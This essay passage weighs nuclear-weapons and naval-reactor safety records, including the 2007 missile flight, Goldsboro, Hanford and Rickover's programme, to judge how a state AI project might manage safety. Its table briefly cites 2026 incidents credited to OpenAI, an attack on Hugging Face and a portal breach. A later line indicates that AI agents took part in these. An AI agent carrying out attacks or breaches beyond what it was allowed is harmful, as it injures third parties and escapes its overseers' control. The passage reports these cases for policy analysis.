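Military officials sometimes put readiness ahead of known dangers. In 1974 a vice-president of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, warned the government that older bombs on alert aircraft might explode in a fire or crash, and urged it to refit or retire them. Six years later, a bomber carrying some of these bombs caught fire on the ground in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The Air Force had left the warning largely unanswered for years, longer than the weeks or months for which OpenAI ignored warnings.

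Governments have also kept accidents and risky experiments secret for much longer than OpenAI did:

| Event | Who was responsible | When outsiders learned the important facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI | About six weeks later |
| Breach of the Australian portal, 2026 | OpenAI | About three months later |
| Six nuclear-armed missiles flown across the US by mistake, 2007 | US Air Force | About a week later, after officers told a newspaper |
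| Goldsboro crash, 1961 | US Air Force | The crash was news at once; the engineer's memo became public in 2013 |
| Deliberate release of radioactive iodine at Hanford, 1949 | Atomic Energy Commission and US Air Force | 1986 |

Unequal disclosure makes state and private safety records harder to compare. A developer that reports its failures looks worse than one that hides them, so a secret AI project might appear safer than OpenAI for decades without being safer.

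The US Navy's reactor programme is the best example of a state project taking care over safety. By the Navy's count, its ships have travelled more than 170 million miles under nuclear power, with over 7,000 reactor-years of operation and no reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than 30 years and interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors himself. His successors have served eight-year terms and answer to both the Navy and the Energy Department, so a commander in a hurry can't easily overrule them. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, with 228 people aboard, but it doesn't attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

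The Soviet navy used similar reactors with much worse results. Reactor accidents on just three of its submarines killed more than 25 people. Safety under state control can therefore be excellent or terrible for the same technology, depending in large part on how the state runs the programme.

### How far the records apply to AI

Rickover's engineers understood the physics of a reactor and could learn from thousands of reactor-years of operation. Even so, 7,000 reactor-years without an accident rule out only accident rates above about one in 2,300 per reactor-year, which falls well short of proving the one-in-10,000 standard for meltdowns. An AI project could copy the Navy's training, inspections and independent authority, but it couldn't be as confident of its safety, because it would have far fewer trials and its first serious failure might be permanent.

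The weapons record is mainly evidence about how institutions behave. It gives good reason to expect a military AI project to hide its mistakes and resist safety changes that reduce readiness, but it provides little evidence about whether soldiers would choose worse alignment methods. OpenAI's record is more directly relevant to the technical problem, but it covers only one company over a few months, and the agents involved were far from decisive.

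A peacetime civilian project would probably be safer than a wartime military one, but civilian control doesn't guarantee safety. The commission that took part in the release at Hanford was civilian, while Rickover's programme was part of a navy during the Cold War. Deadlines, secrecy and independent authority seem to matter more than whether a project is civilian or military. A civilian laboratory that published much of its safety research and had no close rival could be more careful than today's companies. A secret military project whose leaders feared China was months ahead would probably be less safe than most of those companies, even if it had better security.

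Bostrom's suspicion therefore fits some delays much better than others. A national pause that exempted the military would remove the state project's domestic competitors, but it would also drive away some alignment researchers, and the race with China would continue. An agreement that also bound China would ease that race and give a government time to build a programme like the Navy's. Rickover took charge of naval reactors in 1949, and the first nuclear submarine did not go to sea under nuclear power until January 1955.
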